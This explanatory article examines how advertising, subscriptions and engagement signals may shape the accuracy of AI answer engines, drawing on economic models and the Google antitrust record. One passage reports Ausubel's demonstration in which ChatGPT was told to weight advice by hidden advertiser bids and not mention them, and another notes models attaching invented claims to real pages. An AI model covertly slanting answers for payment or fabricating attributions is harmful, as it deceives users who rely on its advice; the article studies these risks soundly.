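# How advertising and engagement incentives shape the accuracy of answer engines

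## What answer engines are, how they earn money and what makes an answer accurate

An answer engine is a service that replies to a question with a written answer instead of a list of links. The answer usually comes from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, which draws on web pages the service has just retrieved. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and Perplexity all work this way when they search the web. Google has two answer engines within its search engine. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear on the results page, usually above the links. AI Mode is a conversational interface that replaces the ordinary results page with an AI answer.

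More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026). Many of them pay nothing, so advertisers, subscribers and business customers have to cover the cost. Some researchers worry that these sources of income make the answers less accurate. A single confident answer is quick to read and pleasant to get, while a hedged answer, which states its uncertainty, its conditions or the disagreement among its sources, takes more effort to read. If confident answers earn more money even where hedged ones are more accurate, answer engines will drift towards confidence whatever their makers intend. Interpreting the evidence on whether this happens requires knowing who pays whom, and for what.

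### One question, two routes

Google's guide for advertisers, *About ads and AI Overviews*, uses the example question "why is my pool green and how do I clean it". The question is useful to follow because it starts as a request for information and often leads to a purchase.

An ordinary search engine does most of its work before anyone enters a query. It copies and indexes billions of pages in advance, then ranks those that match the query. PageRank, the method Google introduced in 1998, judged a page partly by the links that pointed to it, as Communications of the ACM's *In Search of Better Search* recounts. The user then sees some sponsored links and a longer list of unpaid ones. If the user clicks a sponsored link, the advertiser pays Google. A click on an unpaid link, called an organic click, earns Google nothing directly but brings the site a visitor.

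Referral traffic is the visits a site gets through links on another service. The site's owner earns money from these visits through banner ads, subscriptions or sales of products such as chlorine. Google can earn money from them too, because it places ads on other companies' sites. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes visits from results pages to sites as the business model of the open web. Sites let search engines copy their pages because the engines sent readers back.

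An answer engine also begins with retrieval. A common method splits pages into passages and represents each passage as a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. The engine then fetches the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Engineers call the whole process retrieval-augmented generation. The pool-care site earns nothing at this point unless its owner has signed a licensing deal.

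The engine next chooses which of the retrieved passages to give the language model, and a site left out at this stage has little chance of being mentioned. The model then writes the instructions to test the water, remove the debris and vacuum. Writing uses computing power and brings in no money by itself. As far as the public record shows, advertisers cannot openly buy space in the text. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, reviewed the companies' documentation as of May 2026 and found no working service that disclosed an open auction for such space.

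The engine also attaches citations, sometimes after it has written the answer. Maarten de Rijke, who studies information retrieval at the University of Amsterdam, told Communications of the ACM that models often write first and look for evidence later, which makes it more likely that an invented claim will be attributed to a real page. The owner of the cited page earns something only if the reader follows the link.

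Many searches end without the user clicking a link. These are called zero-click searches, though studies define the term differently. UCLA Anderson Review reports that, by the research firm SparkToro's count, as much as 68 percent of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click through to a publicly available website. That figure would include searches in which the user clicked only on something else.

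The last step is advertising. Google matches ads inside an AI Overview to the text of the answer as well as to the question. The pool question is not obviously commercial, but if the overview mentions vacuuming, Google can infer that the user might buy something and show ads for pool vacuum cleaners. The retailer pays Google, and the site that supplied the advice gets none of the money.

Under this arrangement, the wording of the answer helps determine which ads can run. An overview that recommended only adding chlorine and waiting would give the vacuum sellers less to match. Google could therefore have a reason to prefer answers that mention products, but the matching rule is not evidence that it acts on that reason. Google also keeps ads out of AI Overviews on healthcare, finance and politics, where a slanted answer could do the most harm.

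ChatGPT puts its ads below the reply. A separate system turns the conversation into search queries, collects candidate ads and enters them in an auction, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes the auction as relevance-weighted and second-price. In the textbook version, the auctioneer multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's result. Suppose a vacuum maker bids $5 a click with a relevance of 0.4, and a seller of water tests bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. The test seller wins by 2.4 to 2.0 and pays $2.50 a click, because $2.50 times 0.8 equals the vacuum maker's 2.0. Advertisers on ChatGPT can pay for views or for clicks, and the price doesn't depend on whether the answer above the ad was correct in either case.

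### Which services live on what

Google earns most of its money from advertising. Its "Search and other" revenue, most of it from ads, rose 12 percent to $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half of parent company Alphabet's revenue, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Answers have so far been the weaker part of that business. *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reports that growth in search revenue slowed for a second straight quarter and that Google gave lower earnings from AI Mode as one reason.

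Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, also told investors that most AI Mode queries come on top of existing searches, according to The Register, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026). If so, an AI Mode search that earns little need not replace an ordinary search that earns more. Google is in any case trying to close this revenue gap. *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that on the same day Google announced ads in AI Mode for about ten more countries, including India, Canada and Australia, with Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom to follow in the fourth quarter.

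ChatGPT earns money from both advertising and subscriptions. Ads help pay for the Free tier and the low-cost Go tier, and users who dislike them can upgrade, or stay on the Free tier and accept fewer daily messages. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 the ad-free Plus and Pro plans cost $20 and $200 a month, and that OpenAI described subscriptions as its long-term priority. By the end of August, advertising was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI had not yet taken in $1 billion from ads in total. The company also sells enterprise versions and charges developers to use its models.

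Qiu and Mei describe the other three as of May 2026. Microsoft shows ads below Copilot's answers and also sells paid versions. Perplexity sells subscriptions and lets US users buy products through its answers, but says advertisers cannot pay to appear among the related products. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads and unsolicited product placements, so Claude depends on subscribers and business customers.

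A company that sells subscriptions still has an incentive to please its users. If subscribers find the answers tiresome, they can cancel, and the company loses $20 a month from each one.

### Four parts of accuracy

An answer can go wrong in four ways, and money might affect each of them differently.

The most basic requirement for an accurate answer is that it be true. An answer that says vacuuming alone will kill the algae in a pool is false, because killing algae takes chlorine or another algicide.

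Source support means that the cited page contains what the answer attributes to it. Suppose the answer advises running the filter day and night until the water clears, and links to a page that deals only with test strips. The advice is sound, but the citation is bad because a reader couldn't use that page to check the advice.

Accuracy also depends on how confidently an answer is stated. "Your pool has algae" will usually be correct, but dissolved copper can also turn water green, and nobody has tested this water. A hedged answer would be "probably algae, but if the water is clear and only tinted, test for copper first". Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct. Of all the answers an engine gives with 90 percent confidence, nine in ten should be correct. An engine can also be badly calibrated because it hedges too much, as it would if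 it attached "possibly" to the boiling point of water.

Sometimes the justified confidence is too low to give any answer. If a pool owner asks how much chlorine to add without giving the pool's size, the engine should decline to give a figure. Declining for lack of confidence is called abstention, and Communications of the ACM treats chatbots' failure to recognise such cases as a core problem.

Omission is the hardest fault to catch. An answer might recommend acid to correct the water's acidity and chlorine to kill the algae, each with a good source and the right degree of confidence, but leave out that mixing the two releases toxic gas. Every sentence would pass a fact-check. Chirag Shah of the University of Washington told the same magazine that users of AI search sometimes don't know what context is missing from the response. An omission also leaves no false sentence to complain about,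 so a commercial bias, if there is one, could easily take this form.

### Five links between money and accuracy

Weak competition could lower accuracy even if advertisers did nothing. Checking claims against sources costs money, and a company whose users have no alternative may not earn it back. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has found that Google holds substantial and entrenched market power, though UCLA Anderson Review notes that this is not a finding that Google broke the law. Google does have a large rival in ChatGPT, which has roughly a billion users, but how much competition it faces for questions, as opposed to searches for a known website, is open to argument.

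Paid influence, the link most people think of, occurs when an advertiser's money changes the answer itself. OpenAI states that this does not happen in its answers. Separate code for ads and answers, of the kind EconoTimes describes, blocks the most direct route, in which the winner of the ad auction gets a favourable mention in the text. It cannot rule out slower routes, such as a company coming to favour a model whose answers happen to attract more valuable ads. Qiu and Mei argue that commercial influence becomes harder to identify as it moves from naming a product to framing the options, then to steering what the user does, and finally to shaping what the user wants over the long term. They treat omission as a form of framing that users cannot easily detect or contest.

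Companies collect engagement signals, which are records of user behaviour such as clicks, ratings and return visits, and use them to rank results or train models. If users give higher ratings to answers that sound confident, training on those ratings will make a model's answers sound more confident, even when they are false. This could happen at a subscription service as easily as at one that sells ads.

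The remaining two links involve the websites. When readers don't click through from an answer to its sources, those sites lose income, and their owners may write less, write worse or put their pages behind a paywall. Marti Hearst of the University of California, Berkeley, warned in Communications of the ACM that people would then have "little motivation" to keep writing and maintaining web pages. The damage would be delayed and would affect every engine that draws on the open web, including those without ads.

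The sites that stay in business compete to be cited. A pool vacuum maker can get its product into an answer without paying the engine by publishing a page on green pools in a style that retrieval systems tend to pick up. The industry calls this generative engine optimization. Some of it is just clear writing, which probably helps accuracy.

### Why a wrong answer proves little

Suppose an engine that carries ads tells the pool owner to buy a vacuum when the water needed chlorine. The ads may have influenced the answer, but the model may instead have misinterpreted an accurate page or repeated an error from an inaccurate one. An ad-free engine using the same pages might have made the same mistake. To attribute the error to ads, we need to know what the same engine would have answered under a different source of income.

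Qiu and Mei put this comparison into a formula. They define commercial influence as

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the promoted product, u the user's preferences and c the context, such as the conversation so far. The symbol π stands for the commercial intervention, and "do" means that someone deliberately sets it, as in an experiment, instead of observing it. The influence is the probability that the engine recommends the product with the intervention in place (the first term) minus the probability without it (the second term).

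The same subtraction works for errors. If an engine gets 120 of 1,000 questions wrong with the ad system on, its error rate is 12 percent. If it still gets 120 wrong with the ad system off, the ads have added nothing to that rate. If it gets only 90 wrong, the ads account for three of the 12 percentage points, and the other nine have other causes.

Comparing different companies' products does not show how advertising affects accuracy, because the models, retrieval systems and users also differ. Even two tiers of one product may run different models. Communications of the ACM reports that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University found higher error rates in paid chatbots than in free ones. That finding does not show that subscription fees cause mistakes, and the same kind of comparison cannot show that advertising does.

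Switching ads off for a random half of users measures only what the ads do during a conversation. Both groups still use a model that the company chose and trained with its whole business in mind, so an incentive that acted at that earlier stage would affect both equally and wouldn't show up in the difference between them. The effect of websites' lost income is even harder to isolate, because no experiment can create a web whose publishers had kept their readers. Researchers have to approximate it by comparing sites that lost many visitors with similar sites that lost few.

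## Working out when an accurate answer pays

The best-known prediction to test with comparisons like these comes from Google's founders. In an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, which described their prototype before Google carried any advertising, Brin and Page (1998) wrote that they expected advertising-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

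In Brin and Page's prototype, the top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, because PageRank rated the page as important. They thought an engine that sold phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They had also noticed that a major search engine didn't return a large airline's home page when someone searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive ad for that query. Returning the home page would have made the ad unnecessary, and the search engine might have lost the revenue.

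The airline's case matters more for accuracy because the engine could gain from poor results without favouring anyone, as long as the ad beside them was good. Brin and Page did see a limit to this, because some advertisers would still pay to win customers from a competitor or to announce something new, however good the results were. But they didn't work out how poor the results would get, or whether competition from a rival engine would prevent this. Economists later built models to answer both questions.

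### When good free results cost the engine money

An engine's unpaid results compete with its own ads for the user's click. Economists call the resulting loss of income cannibalisation. Taylor's *Search quality and revenue cannibalization by competing search engines* (2013) showed that this loss can keep results poor even when better ones would cost nothing to produce. An earlier version of the model, in Taylor's *Essays on New Internet Marketplaces*, gives the details.

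Each results page has one unpaid link and one ad, and each link has some probability of giving the user what they need. Users know these probabilities, so they click the better link first, and they stop once they are satisfied. Every visit to an engine and every click takes a little time. The engine earns a fixed sum for each click on the ad and nothing for clicks on the unpaid link.

Suppose an engine with no competitors shows 1,000 users an unpaid link that would satisfy 90 percent of them and an ad that would satisfy 60 percent. Users try the unpaid link first, and only the 100 it doesn't satisfy go on to click the ad. If the engine lets the unpaid link's rate fall to 59 percent, all 1,000 click the ad first. A monopolist therefore has a reason to keep its unpaid results no better than its ads, unless many people wouldn't bother to search for the ad alone. In that case, it needs better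 unpaid results to attract them.

A second engine may or may not change this. Suppose 1,000 users divide equally between two engines, the ads and unpaid links on both each satisfy 60 percent of users, and everyone clicks the ad first. Each engine gets 500 ad clicks. If one engine improves its unpaid link to 61 percent, it attracts all 1,000 users, but they now try the unpaid link first, and only the 390 it fails to satisfy click the ad. The engine would lose 110 ad clicks, so neither engine makes the improvement. If the ads and unpaid links satisfied only 40 percent of users, improving one engine's unpaid link to 41 percent would bring it 590 ad clicks instead of 500, and competition would push quality up.

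More rivals make poor quality harder to sustain. With three engines and the 60 percent ad, each gets about 333 clicks, so getting 390 would now be a gain. But easy switching can also limit quality. If visiting another engine takes very little effort, users who don't find what they need through a good unpaid link may try the rival's unpaid link before the first engine's ad. Taylor finds that quality then settles at a ceiling below what the technology allows. Loyal users also produce a ceiling, because an engine that improves wins fewer people from its rival.

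Alexander White's model has a single engine and adds the shops behind the links. White (2008), in *Search Engines*, found that such an engine has an incentive to provide less than the best possible quality, even when better quality costs it nothing. The later version, White (2013), also titled *Search Engines*, lets shops that pay nothing appear among the unpaid results. These shops compete with the advertisers and push prices down, which leaves the advertisers with less money to pay the engine. But good unpaid results also bring in more users.

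White also shows that a monopoly engine can spend too much on quality as well as too little. Its profit depends on the marginal user, who is undecided about whether to search at all. If a faster results page is worth three cents to that person and one cent to the average user, the engine will overspend on speed. If those values are reversed, it will underspend.

The readers who care most about sources and caveats may be people who would use an answer engine anyway, while undecided readers may just want a quick answer. If so, White's reasoning implies that answer engines will put too much effort into speed and too little into sourcing, even without pressure from advertisers.

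It is less clear how much of the cannibalisation argument applies to answers rather than links. An answer that explains how to clear a green pool might replace a click on an ad for a pool-care service, but it can't replace a pool vacuum and might remind the owner to buy one. Early measurements show clicks on sponsored links holding steady with AI Overviews, so cannibalisation may be weak for Google at present.

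### When it pays to send users the long way round

In *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, Hagiu and Jullien (2007) asked when an online intermediary that knows what a user is looking for would sometimes show something else first. They call this search diversion. Supermarkets do something similar when they put bread and milk at the back so that shoppers walk past everything else. An answer engine could do it by discussing pool vacuums before answering a question about chlorine.

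Suppose the page a user wants earns the intermediary 10 cents a visit and an unwanted page earns it 30 cents. If the intermediary sends all 1,000 users straight to the page they want, it earns $100. If it first sends a fifth of them to the unwanted page, and they then carry on to the right one, it earns an average of 16 cents per user. Diversion earns more as long as more than 625 of the 1,000 users keep using the service, so the intermediary can drive away over a third of them and still earn more than it would by guiding everyone accurately.

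Charging users a fee weakens the incentive to divert them, because the intermediary loses the fee from every user who leaves. If each user also pays 10 cents, the intermediary earns 20 cents per user from perfect guidance and 26 cents from diversion, so it now has to keep 770 of the 1,000 users for diversion to pay. Hagiu and Jullien find that fees make diversion less likely in this way but don't generally eliminate it. This gives some support to the view that subscriptions protect users better than advertising does, though it falls well short of a guarantee.

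Their result depends heavily on whether users can see how reliable the intermediary's guidance is. In the basic model, the intermediary announces a level of reliability and sticks to it. Hagiu and Jullien note that if users couldn't observe that level, the intermediary could not sustain guidance any better than a coin toss between two shops. Whatever reliability users expected, it would earn more by diverting a few more of them once they had arrived. Users would work this out and stop expecting guidance better than chance.

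Competition has mixed effects here too. *Search Diversion and Platform Competition* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2013) adds a second platform to the model. When users regard the two platforms as close substitutes, both divert users less than a monopolist would. When the platforms differ moderately, they can divert more than a monopolist, because users are harder to win and each platform tries to earn more from the ones it has. When they differ greatly, each behaves like a monopolist with its own users.

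Alexandre de Cornière and Greg Taylor argued in *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (2019) that whether bias towards one seller hurts users depends on how that seller makes its money. If the things users like also raise the seller's profit per customer, the seller may respond to favourable treatment by improving its offer. If the seller profits at users' expense, as it does when it raises its price, the bias hurts them.

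All of these models let users switch when quality falls, but real users are slower to do so. According to *Appendix I* of the Competition and Markets Authority's market study, search engines compete mainly on quality, especially the relevance of their results. But Burguet, Caminal and Ellman (2017) suggest that a rival "one click away" may not be much of a threat, because of habit, small switching costs and delays in noticing that quality has dropped.

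Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested this in a field experiment that paid some Google users to try Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Those users came to think better of Bing's quality, and many preferred to keep using it. Making people choose an engine hardly increased Bing's share. The researchers estimate that Bing's share would double if habit, mistaken beliefs and inattention played no part. Many people had therefore misjudged the quality of a free and well-known alternative, and it took a payment to get them to try it and correct their view. Google's 2020 study of how poorer results would affect its revenue, which came out in the US antitrust case, also bears on how strong this discipline is.

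### What a returning user is worth

The models above mostly treat a search as a single event. A company that expects to see the same person tomorrow has more to lose. The standard evidence for this is *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), by Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang of Google. They showed groups of users different ads for a period, then showed every group the same ads and compared how often each group clicked. Users had learned to ignore ads in general if they had seen poor ones, and to look at ads if they had seen good ones. Google then gave ad quality more weight in its auction and halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

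This weighs against Brin and Page's warning, because it shows a company giving up immediate revenue because of what its own data showed. But it concerns the quality of ads. A user who clicks a bad ad finds out within seconds, when the page disappoints them, whereas a user who gets a wrong answer may be satisfied with it.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, applied the same long-run reasoning to answer engines. Their model follows a user through a series of questions. Each time, the engine either attaches an ad to its answer or leaves it out, and the user either reads the answer or goes elsewhere, for example to a rival. If v is the appeal of the answer and w the appeal of the alternative, the chance that the user reads the answer is

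exp(v) / (exp(v) + exp(w))

When appeal is equal, the chance is 50 percent. An ad that lowers v by 0.2 reduces that chance to about 45 percent. The engine pays for computing in either case but earns ad revenue only when the user reads an answer that carries an ad.

The model also counts how many answers each user has read without ads and how many with ads. Ad-free answers make the user more likely to come back with another question, and answers with ads make the user less likely to do so. In the basic version, a user who leaves never returns.

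A free user subscribes after reading enough ad-free answers. Seeing ads lowers the number needed, because subscribing removes the ads. Ads can therefore lead some people to subscribe while driving others away. A subscriber stays for good and is worth the monthly profit divided by 1 − β, where β is the weight the company gives next month's money relative to this month's. If a plan brings in $20 a month, costs $8 a month to serve, and β is 0.95, a subscriber is worth $12 divided by 0.05, or $240.

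From these pieces Zhang and colleagues derive a cutoff rule. The engine should show the ad if

(expected ad revenue now) + β × (future value after an ad − future value after an ad-free answer) ≥ 0

The expression in the second pair of brackets is negative when the ad makes the user less likely to stay. Suppose an ad earns 2.4 cents and lowers the chance of keeping the user by one percentage point. If the user's future business is worth $2 in today's money, the ad costs the company 2 cents in lost business and is worth showing. If that business is worth $3, the ad costs 3 cents and isn't worth showing. The company should show the ad only when the user's future business is worth less than $2.40.

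Under the rule, the company should keep ads away from people who strongly dislike them and show ads on questions where advertisers pay well. When a user is close to subscribing, a higher subscription price or a higher cost of serving free users makes the ad-free answer more attractive to the company.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that stronger rivals lead to fewer ads, because annoyed users can switch. This result depends on an added assumption about how competition affects the long-run advantage of ad-free answers, which can fail. In the example above, a good rival might cut the user's worth from $3 to $2, because the user will probably leave anyway. The ad would then become profitable, even if its revenue fell to 2.2 cents. Hagiu and Jullien's moderately different platforms divert more users for much the same reason.

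The researchers then simulated 500 users over 20 periods. An engine that always showed ads earned more at first but lost users and gained subscribers slowly, and switching to ad-free answers later didn't make up for it. The simulation usefully illustrates what the model implies, but the researchers built its users to dislike ads. We would need data on real users to know how quickly ads drive them away from ChatGPT or AI Mode.

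### The variable the model leaves out

Zhang and colleagues' main model does not represent accuracy. The engine chooses only whether to include an ad. If the user reads an ad-free answer, it adds the same amount to their good experience whether it is true or false. The model can therefore predict when a company will hold back on ads, but not when it will spend money on getting the answer right.

Work on advertising inside answers has a similar gap. Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, designed an auction that rejects ads that would damage the answer too much. They measure quality by how closely the answer resembles the one the engine would have given without ads. This guards against distortion by advertisers, but a wrong answer still gets a perfect score if the engine would have given the same answer without ads.

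It is easy enough to add accuracy to the calculation. The following is an illustration, not a result from the literature. Let d be the chance that the user notices an error, L the company's loss when that happens, and c the cost of avoiding the error. Care pays only if

d × L > c

Suppose an extra check costs 0.1 cents an answer and catches one error in every 50 answers, so that avoiding an error costs 5 cents. Suppose also that a user worth $3 becomes ten percentage points more likely to leave after noticing an error, so that each noticed error costs the company 30 cents. The check pays if users notice more than one error in six. If they notice only one in ten, each error costs the company an average of 3 cents, and it makes more money by skipping the check.

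If a user is a subscriber worth $240, a noticed error costs the company $24, and the check pays even if subscribers notice only one error in 400. By this reasoning, a company should check paid answers more carefully than free ones, and an engine that depends on subscribers should check more carefully than one that depends on ads.

Hedging differs because its cost can fall on correct answers too. Suppose a hedge makes an answer slightly tiresome and lowers the chance of keeping a $3 user by 0.2 percentage points, which is worth 0.6 cents. An engine that can't identify which of its 50 answers is wrong has to hedge all of them, at a cost of 30 cents. That cancels the whole gain, even if users notice every error and a hedge prevents all of the damage. The result is the same for a more valuable user, since both the cost and the gain rise to $24 for the $240 subscriber.

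Better calibration does help. If the engine can narrow the likely error down to five answers, hedging costs 3 cents for the $3 user and pays once users notice more than one error in ten. So a company with a well-calibrated model might profit from admitting doubt where a company with a poorly calibrated one would not. Whether real users find hedges even this tiresome has to be tested, and it matters a good deal because the company bears the cost on every hedged answer but benefits only when the answer is wrong.

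### Why users often can't notice

The result of this calculation depends mainly on d, which is probably often small because people usually ask questions when they don't know the answer. The owner of the green pool will find out within a week or so that vacuuming alone hasn't worked. But if the engine recommends slightly too much chlorine, the water clears, and the owner may blame sore eyes on sunscreen. Someone who asks when a treaty was signed and gets the wrong year may never find out.

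Economists distinguish experience goods, which buyers can judge once they have used them, from credence goods, which they can't fully judge even then. A restaurant meal is an experience good, and much medical advice is a credence good. Taylor assumes that users know how good each engine's links are, because people who search often soon learn the average quality. That is reasonable for someone looking for a bookshop, who can easily see whether the link led to one, but much less reasonable for factual answers, many of which are closer to credence goods. Brin and Page had already remarked that bias in search engines is "particularly insidious" because even experts find the engines very hard to evaluate.

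Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) show in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* that exaggeration can make recommendations no better than chance, even for experience goods. In their model, several platforms recommend items to a user's software assistant, and each can exaggerate how well its item fits. If the assistant keeps no record of past exaggeration, one stable outcome is that every platform claims a perfect fit, since none gains by being the only honest one. The assistant then has to choose at random. If three items are worth 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the user, the average result is 0.5, compared with 0.9 for the best item.

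Zheng and colleagues propose that the assistant track how much each platform has exaggerated in the past and discount its claims accordingly. This works slowly because the assistant learns only about items the user has consumed, and the experience it needs grows in proportion to the number of platforms. In a test based on Amazon data, the discounting corrected some of the exaggeration, but users still did worse on average than if they had stayed with their original platform. The model also assumes that the user learns an item's exact value after consuming it, but people who read answers seldom get such good feedback.

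A low chance of detection also affects how much influence a company could sell. In *Auction Design for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Sponsored Search*, Ausubel (2025) proposes that advertisers bid to make an answer's wording more favourable to them. To demonstrate this, Ausubel turned hypothetical bids into ratings and asked ChatGPT to plan a day in Annapolis for a conservative, childless couple. Ausubel told it to base 40 percent of its advice on the ratings and not to mention them. The Rodeway Inn, with a hypothetical bid of $8, replaced the Historic Inns of Annapolis. ChatGPT left out a nudist club with a higher bid.

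To protect the engine's credibility, Ausubel's proposal limits how far bids may shift the user's likelihood of buying. But credibility suffers only when users become suspicious. The couple would have been suspicious of the nudist club but had no reason to suspect the Rodeway Inn. This limit therefore rules out absurd recommendations much more reliably than it rules out second-best ones.

A small d can still be enough when a wrong answer reaches a doctor or a journalist who recognises the mistake and publishes it, because the company may then lose many users at once. If one dangerous answer in 10,000 led to a scandal that cost $100,000, the expected loss would be $10 for each such answer, far more than the 5 cents it cost to avoid an error in the example above. Companies therefore have a much stronger reason to prevent answers that could cause a scandal than to prevent a plausible but wrong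 date.

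## Reading the court record on Google's search quality and revenue

Outsiders can seldom measure how poor results affect a search company's revenue, because only the company can make its results worse on purpose and track the effect. Google did this in 2020, and the outcome became public through an antitrust case. That October, the US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google, alleging that it shut out rivals by paying to be the default search engine on phones and in browsers. After a nine-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) gives Mehta's reasons and quotes many of Google's internal documents.

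Some claims that people cite from the case are only one side's allegations. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024), the plaintiffs argued that weak competition had lowered the quality of search. Mehta found more narrowly, in the passage on monopoly power, that Google could lower its quality without much fear of losing users, which doesn't establish that its results had got worse.

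### A monopolist with the best product

Mehta also found that the industry widely regarded Google as the best general search engine (one that tries to answer any kind of query) in the United States. An Apple executive testified that it was the best "by far". Google's lead was clearest on phones. On desktop computers Bing came close, and one trial exhibit showed Bing ahead on overall preference.

A better rival could still spur Google to improve. In 2017 Google compared loading times for popular queries and found that Bing's first result arrived sooner 98 percent of the time, by about 300 milliseconds. Google started a programme, Project Folly, to speed up its own pages, and the District Court judged it a success. This fits White's argument that a search company will attend to whatever its undecided users care about, such as speed, though a single case is weak support.

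The best search engine available can still be worse than it would have been under stronger competition. Mehta held that Google's contracts had reduced the incentive to invest and innovate in search. Nobody can observe the search engine that Google or a rival would have built without them.

### The 2020 experiment

For about three months in 2020, Google weakened large components of its ranking system to see the effect of losing one point of IS (information satisfaction), a quality score based on human raters' judgments. The components included Navboost, which uses records of users' clicks, and Synonyms, which matches different words for the same thing. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president who worked on search, testified that removing all of Wikipedia from the index would lower IS by about half a point, which is half the loss Google was testing. According to the District Court, a fall of only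 0.66 to 0.99 percent in global search revenue accompanied the drop in quality.

Mehta concluded from this that a significant loss of quality would not cause a significant loss of revenue. But in the opinion's later passage on monopoly power, Mehta wrote that Google would lose no search revenue at all, which contradicts the figures given earlier. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) quotes the stronger version to the appeals court.

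The study mattered legally because search is free. Courts usually judge monopoly power by a company's ability to raise prices, and Mehta treated the ability to lower quality without losing customers as equivalent. He also relied on Google's admission that it doesn't consider whether users will go to specific rivals when it changes its search product. In the same statement, Google said that users would look elsewhere if it failed to satisfy them.

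However, Mehta's finding of monopoly power could stand even if the experiment were worthless. He called the direct evidence of that power limited and relied mainly on Google's 89.2 percent share of US queries and on the obstacles facing new competitors.

Google earned about $146 billion from search advertising in 2021. Losing 0.66 to 0.99 percent of that would amount to roughly $960 million to $1.45 billion a year, although Google's partners would bear part of the loss because they receive a share of the revenue. The District Court found that Google paid more than $26 billion that year for default placement, nearly four times its other search-specific costs combined, so those other costs must have been around $7 billion. Google would have to save something like a seventh to a fifth of them to profit from a one-point drop in quality.

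Switching off a ranking component that already exists probably saves far less than that. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that Google would profit from making its results worse overall. It does suggest that Google could neglect an improvement worth a tenth of a point if building and running it cost more than the loss from going without it, perhaps $100 million to $145 million a year. This estimate assumes that the loss is proportional to the drop in quality. Nayak doubted that for larger changes, testifying that there might be "inflection points" beyond which Google would lose much more traffic.

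The way Google earns money may help explain why revenue fell so little. Only about 20 percent of Google queries have commercial intent, and Google doesn't sell ads on the rest, according to Google's appeal brief as PPC Land (2026) summarises it. A poor answer to a history question therefore loses Google money only if the user later goes elsewhere to shop. In a document that the U.S. Department of Justice cites, Google's chief economist explained that Google answers questions about "ancient history" so that people will also use it to buy frying pans.

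### Ryan Moulton's objection

Ryan Moulton, an engineer who has worked on Google's search rankings for more than 18 years, set up the experiments. In May 2025, Moulton complained on X that the judge had mistaken big numbers for small ones (posts collected in Search Engine Roundtable, 2025). Moulton wrote that people attempt fewer tasks when results get worse and more when results get better, and shared a slide that, in Moulton's words, showed "enormous user growth" from ranking improvements.

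Moulton has a good case that the loss was large. One percent of Google's search revenue is a great deal of money, and a company that could win it back by improving its rankings would have good reason to do so. But Mehta was asking how freely Google could lower its quality, and a firm facing strong competition might expect to lose far more than one percent of its revenue after removing two Wikipedias' worth of information. The court had a percentage for the change in revenue but only an analogy for the change in quality. Without knowing what fraction of Google's total quality one point represents, we can't say how strongly users responded. Moulton added that the Wikipedia comparison was meant to give an intuitive feel for the scale, and that nobody had run the experiment of removing Wikipedia, as far as Moulton knew.

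Moulton also argued that dividing one noisy measurement by another understates the true effect. Suppose that each point of lost quality costs 2 percent of revenue, and that Google estimates this by comparing many past changes to its rankings. If half the variation in the measured quality scores is random error, the line that best fits the data will show a cost of only 1 percent per point. The argument is weaker for a deliberate cut in quality, because Google can directly compare revenue with and without the cut. Errors in the ratings would then make the size of the quality drop uncertain, but wouldn't change the measured revenue loss. The opinion's passages on the study don't explain how Google arrived at the range of 0.66 to 0.99 percent, so it is hard to tell how much of Moulton's criticism applies.

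As a Google employee, Moulton has an obvious interest. Moulton also never saw the effect on ad revenue, because Google keeps such figures from its search engineers. The evidence Moulton gave is about how much people use Google, which is only part of what the court was considering.

The length of the test is a more serious limitation, because three months may be too short for users to change their habits. In another post, Moulton noted that short-term and long-term measures of usage can move in opposite directions. The Google researchers who studied ad quality had likewise found that users learn gradually which links to trust. The long-run loss from poor results could therefore be well above one percent, though it could also stay low if most people never try an alternative.

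### The 2019 emails about query growth

A user who doesn't find what they need may search again, which creates another chance to show an ad. Emails among the trial exhibits show Google executives arguing about this in early 2019. Search revenue was falling short of its target, and the company had declared a "code yellow", its term for an urgent problem. Advertising executives wanted faster growth in the number of queries. Ben Gomes, who then ran search, objected that the search team was becoming too involved with ads. He also pointed out that Google could easily raise the number of queries in ways that hurt users, for instance by turning off spelling correction.

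When the emails attracted wide attention in 2024, some commentators alleged that Google had later worsened its rankings to increase revenue. Google denied this, saying that its ad systems don't affect the unpaid results and that its March 2019 ranking update was meant to improve quality.

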